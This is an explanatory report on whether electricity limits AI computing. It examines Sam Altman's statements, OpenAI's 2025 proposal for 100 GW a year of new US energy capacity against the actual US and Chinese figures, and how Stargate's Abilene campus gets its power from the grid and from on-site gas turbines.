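# OpenAI's case that electricity limits the growth of AI computing

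## What Altman says about electricity and computing

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, trains and runs its models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. The biggest of these draw as much electricity as a city. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to argue publicly that the supply of electricity, more than the supply of chips, limits how much AI computing anyone can build. OpenAI then asked the US government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. The company has a large stake in the matter because it is building Stargate, a data centre programme, with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners. They launched it in January 2025 with a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts.

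### From power plant to chip

Electricity reaches a chip in stages. A power plant generates it, high-voltage transmission lines carry it to the region where it will be used, and local lines and substations deliver it at a voltage the site can take. A new plant or large user must first go through interconnection, the studies, upgrades and approvals required to connect to the grid. Inside the data centre, the chips also depend on transformers, cooling equipment and backup systems. A delay at any stage leaves the chips idle, even when every other stage has spare capacity.

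In May 2025, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators that his company had gone from nothing to roughly 400 megawatts at a site in southeastern Wisconsin, which made it the state's largest industrial user of electricity (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Microsoft put in money so that the local utility could expand its generation. It then had to get that power through the grid to the data centre, and proposed a rate increase on itself to pay for the work.

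A gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, measures power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity or a data centre draws it. A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at one moment. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a constant load of one GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. Hardly any plant runs at full capacity all year, and its capacity factor is its average output divided by its capacity. For example, a one-GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 per cent delivers about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what a data centre drawing a constant one GW would use.

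The same gap between peak and average demand explains why comparisons with households vary so much. In a statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), OpenAI equated 1,000 megawatts with the average demand of roughly 700,000 households, or 1.4 kilowatts each. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, compared the 1.2 gigawatts of Stargate's first large site, in Abilene, Texas, with 313,000 family homes at peak load, or 3.8 kilowatts each. Both can be right, since homes draw far less than their peak for most of the year, but a grid needs enough generating capacity to meet that peak.

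In economics, an input is the binding constraint when more of it would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a company owns chips that need three GW but has powered buildings for only two. It can run two GW of computing. If it bought another GW of chips, they would sit in a warehouse. Another GW of powered buildings would raise its computing by half, and the company would then need more of both to grow further. The binding constraint can therefore change within a single round of purchases, and it need not be the expensive input.

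### The statements of 2025

Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee his view of energy on 8 May 2025, more strongly in speech than in writing. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) lists energy as one of several needs, along with chips, training data and supercomputers. In his spoken opening, he predicted a decade of "abundant intelligence and abundant energy" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). But when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about regulation, he named the key inputs to AI as compute, algorithms and data, with energy at most implied by compute.

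Altman's much-quoted passage came in reply to Senator Ted Budd, who had just described energy as in many ways the key to the race against China. Altman said robots would eventually make chips and network equipment, and make them ever more cheaply, "but an electron is an electron". The cost of AI would therefore "converge to the cost of energy", and its abundance would be "limited by the abundance of energy". He could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. Senator John Curtis then asked how to protect other customers from higher bills. Altman called for "much more supply, more generation", with natural gas in the short term, solar for some applications, and later, he hoped, advanced fission and fusion.

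In September Altman published a short blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, that set a target of building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expected reaching that pace to take years. The factory would produce 52 GW a year, which would cost $2.6 trillion at Stargate's rate of $50 billion per GW. The Texas grid typically runs at around 80 GW, according to Fortune (2025), so the factory would add a load equal to that of Texas in about eighteen months. The post describes power as one layer of the work, along with chips, building and robotics. Altman also complained that other countries were building both chip factories and energy production much faster than the United States.

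Altman measured computing in gigawatts, as the industry often does. He wrote that ten gigawatts might be enough for AI to cure cancer or to tutor every student on earth. Measuring computing this way makes electricity look like the natural limit, because a gigawatt measures only the power that goes into a data centre. The useful work that comes out also depends on the chips and the software.

By October Altman was putting electricity first. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage on the 17th, and *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, from Conversations with Tyler, has the full exchange. Cowen asked why the industry did not just make more GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and Altman replied that "we need to make more electrons". When Cowen asked what the ultimate binding constraint was, Altman said only that people were working hard on it. Cowen then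 asked what one thing Altman would want more of in order to have more compute, and Altman answered "Electrons." He twice named natural gas as the short-term source. In the long term he expected fusion and solar to dominate, but he would not guess at the ratio between them. The phrase "binding constraint" is Cowen's, though Altman's answer to the reworded question closely fits the definition.

### A claim about cost and a claim about quantity

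These statements make two different claims, and one could be true without the other. In the Senate, Altman predicted that energy will make up most of the cost of AI once machines can make everything else cheaply. He told Cowen that more electricity would increase the amount of computing now, but more chips would not.

Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW works out at $50 billion per GW. Assuming the equipment lasts five years, that is $10 billion per GW a year. One GW running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $438 million at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Gillett put Abilene's cost at well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, or at least $33 billion per GW. The table gives electricity's share of the yearly total for both projects, at the assumed electricity price and at twice that price.

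| Cost of building one GW | Electricity at $50 per MWh | Electricity at $100 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4% | 8% |
| $33 billion | 6% | 12% |

These calculations leave out interest, staff and repairs, which would shrink electricity's share further. Electricity is now a small part of the cost of computing, and the forecast that it will become the main part depends on very cheap hardware. For electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour to make up half of the total, a gigawatt of data centre would have to cost about $2.2 billion, one twenty-third of Stargate's cost per gigawatt. Altman named robots as the way costs would fall, but gave no date.

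The claim about quantity is consistent with the same arithmetic only if developers cannot get enough power in time, even at high prices. A developer could pay double for electricity and see its total costs rise by about four per cent. Leaving $50 billion of equipment idle for sixteen days would waste as much money as a year of electricity costs. Developers in that position would pay almost any ordinary price for power.

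Other witnesses at the May hearing described it in the same terms. Michael Intrator, who runs the data centre company CoreWeave, said that getting power was different from getting it at scale, and he expected the existing system's spare capacity to run out. Smith complained that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft could typically get its state and local permits in six to nine.

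The most concrete evidence came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who appeared on a podcast with Altman in November 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether the industry might end up with too much computing. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Nadella's reply that his problem was not the supply of chips but that "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A shell here is a data centre building with power and water in place. Nadella was describing the warehouse case from the definition above, and the chips were his own company's. He was less clear about which stage had failed, because he blamed both "power" and the ability to finish buildings fast enough close to power. Slow construction could cause the same problem even in a country with plenty of power plants.

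On that podcast, Altman himself warned that if very cheap energy arrived at scale, companies with existing supply contracts could lose badly. That worry is reasonable for someone who believes that power is scarce now and that fusion is coming.

### Whether demand has to grow

All of this assumes that the world needs much more computing. Sasha Luccioni, the climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, disputed that premise a week after the Senate hearing in *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025). She wrote that Altman's statement makes sense if one accepts that bigger models on more hardware are the best way forward, which she does not. She argued that developers can train smaller models that match larger ones with a fraction of the computing, or shrink existing models until they run on a laptop. She also objected that a race for scale favours the few companies that can pay for it.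 On her account, the shortage of electricity results from a choice those companies made.

Altman replies, in effect, that efficiency will not reduce total demand for computing. Cowen suggested to him that superintelligence might need little computing. Altman granted that engineers would make very smart models with much less of it, but thought people would always want more compute if it were cheaper, as they do with energy. He made the same comparison in a talk at Stanford. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, he said there was a huge shortage of computing and demand might well exceed what all the hardware under construction could supply. He told Cowen he did worry about a change in the technology, such as a switch to optical computing, that would strand much of the investment. Even then, he said, "the energy is the energy", and that part of the investment would keep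 its value.

Cheaper computing raises total electricity use only if demand grows faster than the electricity needed for each task falls, and Altman's published figures do not show whether it does. In his written testimony, he said the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is roughly thirtyfold over 18. In Texas that September, according to Fortune, he said ChatGPT's usage had grown tenfold in the previous 18 months. Cost is only a rough proxy for electricity, and "usage" could mean several things. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that people doing the same tasks on equally capable models would have needed less computing in total. Demand rises if users move to larger models and heavier tasks as these become available. They seem to have done so, which supports Altman's forecast. Luccioni's point also applies, because OpenAI decides which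 models to build and earns money when people use them more.

### What changed in 2026

In early February 2026 Altman appeared on TBPN, a live technology talk show, which lists chip, power and compute bottlenecks among the subjects of the interview. According to a second-hand summary, TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), he said that chips were the constraint then and that energy would probably become the constraint by 2027. If the summary is accurate, he had reversed the order he gave Cowen less than four months earlier.

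Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a Washington conference on 24 March that the shortage "right now" was of memory chips, and that "it's been power in the past." Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that he still counted US energy supply among the potential bottlenecks.

In India that February, Altman defended the amount of electricity AI uses. He argued that a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained model and a trained human use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure, Fortune (2026) reported. He conceded that concern about total consumption was "fair" and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026). Fortune also cited his June 2025 figure of 0.34 watt-hours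 per ChatGPT query. At that rate, one GW would cover about 70 billion queries a day. Simple questions like those of 2025 therefore cannot explain a need for tens of gigawatts, most of which must come from training and much heavier uses.

The heavier uses are prominent in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, signed on 31 July. The title echoes Altman's post of the previous September, but the text does not mention electricity. Friar wrote about getting more from each unit of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, had helped to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent, and better handling of context had raised its score on a reasoning benchmark while cutting its output to a sixth. Altman had wanted a gigawatt a week, but Friar wanted "the right capacity, at the right time, against credible demand". The omission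 of electricity is only weak evidence that power had stopped being a problem, because a finance chief has her own reasons to stress thrift after a round of price cuts.

OpenAI returned to the subject of electricity on 2 November, this time with an offer to the grid. In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, the company promised to work out arrangements for its future campuses to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, noted that the promise covers US campuses that OpenAI develops directly. The first is a planned campus in Georgia, with up to 1,000 megawatts of flexible demand. Such an offer is useful where the grid lacks capacity for a few hours of extreme demand, but it would do little for a country that lacked energy all year round.

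OpenAI no longer names electricity as its main current limit. Within a year, its executives named electricity, then chips, then memory. Conditions may have changed that fast, since a company that finds power for its data centers will next run short of the hardware that goes inside them. These changes don't affect Altman's long-run forecast.

### How much weight the statements can bear

Altman has a financial and political interest in electricity supply. OpenAI buys vast amounts of computing and gains if public policy makes power plentiful. He has also backed fission and fusion startups, including Helion, a fusion company he mentioned in his Senate opening statement. At the same hearing, on the separate question of whether American AI products would win, he admitted to "talking my book a little bit". These interests don't make him wrong about electricity, but they do mean that his repeating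 the point adds little evidence for it. His statements are still good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Washington and when.

Remarks that cut against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Lightcap's is the clearest example, because OpenAI was asking for a national effort on power and gained nothing by saying its power problem was in the past. Nadella's is mixed. Admitting to idle chips is embarrassing for a chief executive, but it also helped him dismiss the fear of a glut. He did not say how many chips were idle or name a site. To check his claim, an outsider would need Microsoft's inventory and the dates when its buildings were finished and its grid connections went live.

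## The request for 100 gigawatts a year

In three policy papers between June and October 2025, OpenAI set out what it wanted the US government to do about electricity. The papers are better evidence of the company's aims than Altman's interviews, because they name the laws and programmes it hoped to change. They are weaker evidence about electricity itself, because OpenAI chose the figures and at least one of them does not mean what it seems to.

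### From June to October

In March 2025 Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican who had just launched a House working group on AI and energy, asked for outside advice. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* quotes the comments that Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, sent her in June. Park recommended a mix of natural gas, nuclear, renewables and geothermal, and named three "growing choke points": transformers, chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Of the three, only transformers relate to electricity. Lightcap said the following March that memory was short. The article mentions no target for new power plants.

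By September OpenAI had put China's power plants at the centre of its case. Its blueprint *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) opens with the 429 GW of capacity that China added in 2024, more than eight gigawatts a week. OpenAI called the difference between China and the United States the "Electron Gap", and repeated Altman's statement to the Senate that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy. It still proposed no target for the United States.

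On 27 October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), urging the government to set a national target of 100 GW a year of "new energy capacity". Lehane (2025) argued that limited electricity generation threatens the US lead in AI. He wrote that China treats power capacity as the foundation of industrial strength, and had added 429 GW in a year when the US added 51. He expected 100 GW a year to meet ordinary demand as well as AI's, replace retiring plants, and make energy cheaper for everyone.

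The weakest part of the argument is the link between power plants and the AI race. China's building record shows how fast a country can add capacity, but Lehane offered no evidence that Chinese AI companies were gaining ground because of it. He also didn't explain how he arrived at 100 gigawatts a year. That is less than a quarter of what China added in 2024, so it would narrow the gap with China but not close it.

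Axios (2025) reported that the letter also included requests for protection from state laws and for legal immunity for companies doing certain safety tests.

### Money, materials and permits

Lehane wanted Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to cover the factories' suppliers, transformers and the special steel inside them, AI servers, and AI data centres. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, especially in copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths, markets he accused China of distorting. He thought direct funding could cut the wait for transformers, switchgear and cables from years to months. He also proposed a strategic reserve of metals and raw semiconductor materials, modelled on the country's oil reserve, to steady prices and give domestic producers the confidence to expand.

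Cheaper transformers help anyone who wants to deliver electricity, but a tax credit for data centres lowers the cost of building them and so adds to demand for electricity, which Lehane said the country was short of.

In the September blueprint OpenAI had gone further and asked the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put some orders ahead of others. OpenAI wanted AI projects to have priority access to gas turbines, large transformers, switchgear, backup generators, storage, electrical steel and solar equipment. In the short run, priority does not increase the supply of turbines, so an AI project that moves ahead takes one from another buyer, possibly a utility trying to serve the same region. OpenAI answered that the Act can also expand domestic manufacturing. Lehane's letter relies on the Act's funding powers and does not repeat the request for priority.

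Lehane asked for shorter permitting deadlines under the Clean Water Act, faster air permits for projects that the grid needs to stay reliable, and AI tools to help agencies with their reviews. Smith had described this kind of permitting delay to the Senate. OpenAI also backed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to shorten federal environmental reviews, and in November Park (2025) urged the House committee handling the bill to advance it.

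The last item was labour. Lehane cited an analysis, which OpenAI had commissioned, estimating that the company's own plans would need 20 per cent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics over five years. He proposed local "AI Hubs", with federal funding, to connect companies with community colleges and trade schools. The estimate is a reason to train more people, but it also makes the 100 GW target look harder to meet, because electricians working on data centres aren't available to wire power plants.

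### The target against what the US builds

The blueprint puts existing US capacity at 1,251 GW, so OpenAI was asking the country to add about 8 per cent of that every year. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, supports Lehane's figure for 2024. Its *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024* reports 50.5 GW of additions. The record is 58 GW, set in 2002, and all but 1 GW of that was gas, according to EIA (2025). OpenAI's target would require about 1.7 times that record every year.

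Developers have since moved some way towards 100 GW a year. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that they added 53 GW in 2025 and plan to add 86 GW in 2026. But the 2025 total was below the 64 GW they still expected in the middle of that year. If they fall short by the same proportion in 2026, they will add about 71 GW.

Both totals include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Batteries made up 15 GW of the additions in 2025 and 24 GW of the plans for 2026. Without them, the totals drop to 38 and 62 GW. Lehane did not say whether his "new energy capacity" includes storage, and that alone could determine whether the country looks close to the target or far from it.

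The kind of plant matters even more. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, 100 GW of new solar would deliver 219 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The same capacity in efficient gas plants running at 60 per cent would deliver 526 TWh. Both capacity factors are assumptions, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that gas plants typically run at much higher capacity factors than solar farms.

Some of that energy would go to Lehane's other two purposes, meeting ordinary demand and replacing retired plants. The US uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected demand to grow by 2 per cent annually through 2027, or about 85 TWh a year. EIA lists 9 GW of retirements in 2023. Replacing that much capacity each year would take another 40 TWh if the old plants ran half the time. The remaining energy could supply about 11 GW of constant new load from the solar build, or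 about 46 GW from the gas build.

Even if it were all solar, one year of new capacity at the target rate would generate enough electricity annually to cover Stargate's whole 10 GW commitment. But solar produces nothing at night, so an all-solar system would also need a great deal of storage or backup. Altman's goal of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week comes to 52 GW a year. If OpenAI built all of that in the United States and ran it constantly, it would use more electricity than even an all-gas build would have left after meeting the growth in demand that the IEA forecasts. That forecast already includes some growth in data centres, so this comparison counts a little demand twice, but not enough to make solar alone sufficient.

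### China's 429 gigawatts by source

Caroline Wang, an analyst at Climate Energy Finance, broke down the Chinese figure using data from China's National Energy Administration. The table uses her capacity figures. Each capacity factor is a source's output in 2024 divided by what it could have produced running nonstop, based on the average of its capacity at the start and end of the year. The last column applies those factors to the new plants.

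| Source | Added in 2024 | Share of additions | Capacity factor | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277.2 GW | 65% | 13% | 316 TWh |
| Wind | 79.3 GW | 18% | 23% | 160 TWh |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 54.1 GW | 13% | 50% | 237 TWh |
| Hydropower | 14.4 GW | 3% | 34% | 43 TWh |
| Nuclear | 3.9 GW | 1% | 86% | 29 TWh |
| Total | 429 GW | 100% | 21% | 785 TWh |

China's additions therefore amount to about 90 GW of constant output. The solar factor is probably a little too low, because China added a quarter of the year's new solar capacity in December, and that capacity had hardly begun to produce electricity (Wang, 2025, *Monthly China Energy Update*).

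The breakdown fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the gap. In the blueprint, OpenAI called the gap "most striking in new and advanced technologies" and pointed to China's 33 nuclear reactors under construction, against none in the United States. Utility Dive puts the number of Chinese reactors at 28. But nuclear made up only 1 per cent of China's additions in 2024, while solar and wind made up 83 per cent. Neither the blueprint nor the letter mentions wind power. The blueprint lists fusion, geothermal, advanced nuclear, storage and "next-generation light-powered technologies", which seems to mean better solar panels, as energy priorities.

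The two national totals are also calculated differently. China's 429 GW is the net change in capacity over the year, from 2,920 to 3,349 GW, while the American 51 GW counts new plants without subtracting those that closed. If US retirements in 2024 were close to the previous year's 9 GW, the net US increase would be about 42 GW, and the gap slightly wider than Lehane reported.

### Twelve per cent of what

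Lehane wrote that China's 429 GW was "more than half of all global electricity growth", and that the US contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12 per cent matches the US figure as a share of China's (51 divided by 429 is 11.9 per cent), though most readers would take it as the US share of world growth. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), the post announcing the letter on the same day, describes the 51 GW as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase".

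OpenAI's blueprint credits the "more than half" figure to the IEA. The IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity* does attribute more than half of the world's growth in electricity demand in 2024 to China, but OpenAI applied that share to a count of new power plants. The two measures can differ because a country can build plants faster or slower than its electricity use grows.

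The blueprint also explicitly gives 12 per cent as the US share of global electricity growth, with the same citation, but the IEA's summary contains no such figure. The figure may still be close. World demand grew by roughly 1,100 TWh in 2024. The US share was about 8 per cent if US demand rose by 2 per cent, as the IEA estimates, or about 11 per cent using the EIA's figure of 3 per cent growth in generation. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* puts the share of all advanced economies combined at 17 per cent. The confusion looks more like carelessness than exaggeration, since an 8 per cent share would have made the American position look worse.

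### Objections to the target

Capacity is a poor measure of usable power, as the solar and gas example shows. This is a serious problem for a target set only in gigawatts, because the country could meet it with very different amounts of energy. It matters much less for the comparison with China, because American additions in 2025 were also mostly solar and batteries. At typical capacity factors, those additions come to about 12 GW of constant output. China's 2024 additions come to 90 GW on the same basis, between seven and eight times as much, which is close to the ratio in raw capacity.

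A more serious problem for OpenAI is that China built those plants for its whole economy. According to the IEA, industry accounted for almost half of the growth in Chinese electricity demand from 2022 to 2024, and data centres for around 3 per cent. Data centres used a little over 100 TWh in 2024, about 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Lehane could fairly reply that his target also covered the whole American economy, and that a country that builds this much can supply data centres whenever it chooses. But China's output rose by about 540 TWh in 2024, so other users take most of what a year's new plants can produce.

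The phrase "electron gap" also recalls the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range bombers and spy-plane photographs later showed that it was not. Unlike the bomber estimates, China's figures hold up reasonably well. Xinhua's *Renewable energy accounts for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025) gives 373 GW of new renewables from the same official data, and EIA's *China’s solar capacity installations grew rapidly in 2024* (2025) uses the 277 GW of solar. The inference drawn from these figures may still mislead, because even an accurate count of Chinese solar farms is little help in predicting who will have the better AI models.

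OpenAI asked for a tax credit on data centres while planning to use many of them itself. At Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, each percentage point of credit could be worth up to $500 million per gigawatt to the site's owner. In the blueprint, OpenAI also supported federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Its best defence is that transformers, trained electricians and faster permits would help every electricity customer, and those parts of the request can be justified without the others. In an August 2026 letter to Texas officials, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AI infrastructure "should pay its own way". That is hard to reconcile with a federal subsidy for data centres, unless the company meant only the costs that fall on local communities.

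### Federal policy by late 2026

It is unclear whether any federal agency ever adopted 100 GW a year as a goal, but federal policy later turned against the power sources that could be built fastest. The day after Lehane sent his letter, Latitude Media predicted that a build-out on this scale would be mostly renewables and some gas, because solar and batteries are quick to install and gas turbines have a long backlog. McCarthy (2026) reports that in 2026 the Trump administration phased out tax credits, froze clean-energy permitting and imposed tariffs likely to raise the price of solar.

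McCarthy found that solar, storage and wind still made up 90 per cent of what developers completed in the first half of the year. Batteries contributed 8.3 GW, and EIA (2026) lists plans for another 14 GW by December, which would bring the year's total close to the 24 GW that developers forecast in February.

The effect on later years looks larger. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found that developers cancelled 13.1 GW of planned clean power in 2025, or 4.7 per cent of the total, but only 1.5 GW of planned fossil power. Adjusted for capacity factors, planned gas was roughly level with planned solar and wind. Most of that gas is still years away. *So Much Solar* (Inside Climate News, 2026) counted 207 solar farms among the plants that opened in the first half of 2026, but only three combined-cycle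 gas projects, the efficient kind that can run around the clock.

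## How the Abilene site is powered

Several companies share Stargate's first site, and OpenAI owns very little of it. Lancium supplies the campus and its grid connection, according to Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*. Baxtel's data centre directory entry, *OpenAI*, lists AEP Texas as the local utility. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, built eight data centre buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which owns the chips and runs the buildings for OpenAI. The research firm Sacra reports that Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, are financing the campus through a $15 billion joint venture. Most public statements about the site's electricity therefore come from Crusoe.

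### From cleared land to eight buildings

Construction began in June 2024. Crusoe planned to open the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and all eight, with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, by mid-2026. On 30 September 2025, it announced that the first two were live (Oladimeji, 2025, *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and regulatory filings, thinks only one was fully running by then. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the second to December and the third and fourth to around May 2026.

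On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had received six of the eight buildings and handed them to its customer. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that those two were operating by 1 November, but this assumes they took as long to finish as an earlier building.

Each building has 103 megawatts of computing equipment, 824 megawatts in all. The 1.2-gigawatt figure, about 150 megawatts per building, also includes cooling and everything else on the site.

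### The grid connection and the gas plant

Abilene gets electricity from the public grid and from a gas plant on the campus. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid, which serves most of the state. In a statement quoted in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe says the site "connects directly to the ERCOT grid" and draws primarily from the region's renewable energy.

The campus has two substations. The smaller, rated at 200 MW, dates from 2022, two years before work on the data centre began. The larger, rated at 1 GW, looked nearly finished in satellite images from January 2026 and complete by late July. Their combined capacity matches the planned 1.2 GW, so the developers evidently wanted the grid to be able to power the whole campus. They were somewhat late, as promotional material from May 2025 had promised contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of that year,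 according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation published in July 2026.

The gas plant has a capacity of 360.5 megawatts and a reported cost of up to $500 million. A January 2025 filing for the plant, described by Data Center Dynamics, lists ten simple-cycle turbines, which start quickly but waste more heat than a combined-cycle plant. GE Vernova and Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, supplied five each. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives the five GE LM2500 turbines a capacity of 34.1 megawatts each, which leaves 38 megawatts for each of the five Solar Titan 350s.

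At that price, enough turbines for the entire campus would cost about $1.7 billion, around 4 per cent of Gillett's figure of $40 billion or more for the site. Fuel and spare units would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of idle chips.

### Backup or regular supply

Crusoe has consistently described the gas plant as backup. Its March 2025 announcement, published in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), mentions gas turbines for the "back-up power supply", and the company told Floodlight in 2026 that it would use them only for backup. But the January 2025 filing lists the plant's purpose as "primary and backup power". Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, which lists the plant under its name in state records, does not class the existing turbines as backup.

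Floodlight found that the permits allow the ten turbines and 62 diesel generators to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A simple-cycle turbine emits roughly half a ton per megawatt-hour, so the limit is high enough for all ten to run almost nonstop. But developers often seek permission for more than they expect to use, and the limit doesn't measure how much the plant has run.

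The filing lists the turbines as "onsite only", which means that they supply the campus and do not sell electricity to ERCOT. Descriptions of Abilene as an off-grid project confuse the turbines' status with that of the campus, which has a grid connection.

The share of the site the plant could power depends on the date. The table is based on Epoch AI's dates and the assumption that each building draws its full 150 megawatts.

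| Date | Buildings in service | Estimated demand | Share the gas plant could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 150 MW | Plant half built |
| January 2026 | 2 | 300 MW | 120% |
| May 2026 | 4 | 600 MW | 60% |
| September 2026 | 6 | 900 MW | 40% |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,200 MW | 30% |

When all eight buildings run at full load, the grid has to supply at least 840 megawatts, so Crusoe's claim that the site draws mainly from ERCOT must be true by then. In early 2026, the plant could have supplied the whole site. Epoch AI considers the smaller substation also enough for the first two buildings, which implies that they drew less than the 300 megawatts listed in the table. If so, the site could have run them without the turbines.

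Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026 show one of the plant's ten turbines running. If the other nine were off, the plant was supplying at most 38 megawatts, about an eighth of what two full buildings would need, and the grid was supplying the rest. The single turbine could have been running as a test. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described the site as using both on-site gas and grid power.

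Cleanview suggests that the turbines let the site start operating before its full grid connection was ready, and would become backup afterwards. The first two buildings apparently did not need the turbines, but the third and fourth may have, because they opened around May 2026, when the larger substation was possibly still unfinished. In a long outage, the turbines could power less than a third of the campus. The owner has applied to burn diesel in the five GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year each, which would help if the gas supply failed. Records of fuel use or operating hours would show how often the turbines run, and TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the plant requires the owner to keep its monitoring records for five years.

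### Whether the buildings waited for power

Abilene is a useful test of Altman's claim that electricity limits computing, because satellite images show when each part of the site was finished. In July 2026, when the larger substation looked complete, workers were still fitting out the last four buildings. Construction or equipment delivery seems to have limited progress on that half of the campus.

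The evidence for the third and fourth buildings is less clear. They looked complete from outside on 24 March, but Oracle said on 22 April that only 200 megawatts was operating at Abilene. The buildings may still have needed chips, testing or the larger substation. But the gas plant was finished by then, and could have powered both buildings if the smaller substation supplied the first two. This doesn't rule out a shortage of electricity elsewhere, because Crusoe had avoided the usual wait by choosing a campus that already had a substation and ordering turbines in December 2024.

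The project also benefited from quick permits. Cleanview estimates that the gas plant took 13 months to build. Floodlight found that Texas had allowed it under minor air permits, which require no public notice or environmental study and are more often used for dry cleaners and car body shops. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the plant, learned of the project only after construction started. Bruce Buckheit, a former federal air enforcement chief, said the developers should have included the first turbines and a later, much larger batch in a single application. The state agency responded that it issues only permits that comply with the rules.

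### The expansion OpenAI gave up

In September 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced a 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene, but by early March 2026 they had dropped it. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, said on 6 March that the company would put the capacity at other sites, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). Argus reported no reason why OpenAI preferred those sites, and neither Oracle nor Crusoe answered its questions.

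A lack of power is a possible reason. Argus noted that the expansion would have needed new substations and large transformers, or its own substantial power plant. But Crusoe soon found another customer for the site, announcing a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft on 27 March (Crusoe, 2026). Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads* describes two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of computing equipment, and a dedicated 900-megawatt power plant with batteries. Microsoft was willing to accept a site that would generate its own electricity. Four months earlier, Nadella had complained that he lacked powered buildings for his chips.

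These appear to be the same two buildings that OpenAI turned down. The developers registered the first with the state in December 2025 (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, *Abilene Building 9*, 2025). The 600-megawatt figure probably covers only the computing equipment, while the 900-megawatt figure covers the whole site. Converge Digest expects the first building online by mid-2027, while Epoch AI, based on filings for the interior work, expects the first in September and the second in November.

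Crusoe's application for more gas turbines is almost certainly for this campus. A second notice from TCEQ describes the new equipment as generation "for onsite consumption in data center buildings". Floodlight counted 41 turbines. At 34.1 megawatts each, they total 1,398 megawatts, the figure Global Energy Monitor lists for a 2027 start. Floodlight described them as an expansion of Stargate, which was correct when Crusoe applied in 2025, but Epoch AI now links the application to the Microsoft buildings.

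The proposed plant's capacity is about 500 megawatts greater than the campus's. A site that depends on its own turbines needs spare ones to cover repairs and breakdowns, which may account for much of the difference. Some of the power could also go to OpenAI's buildings next door, but the notice does not specify which buildings the turbines would serve.

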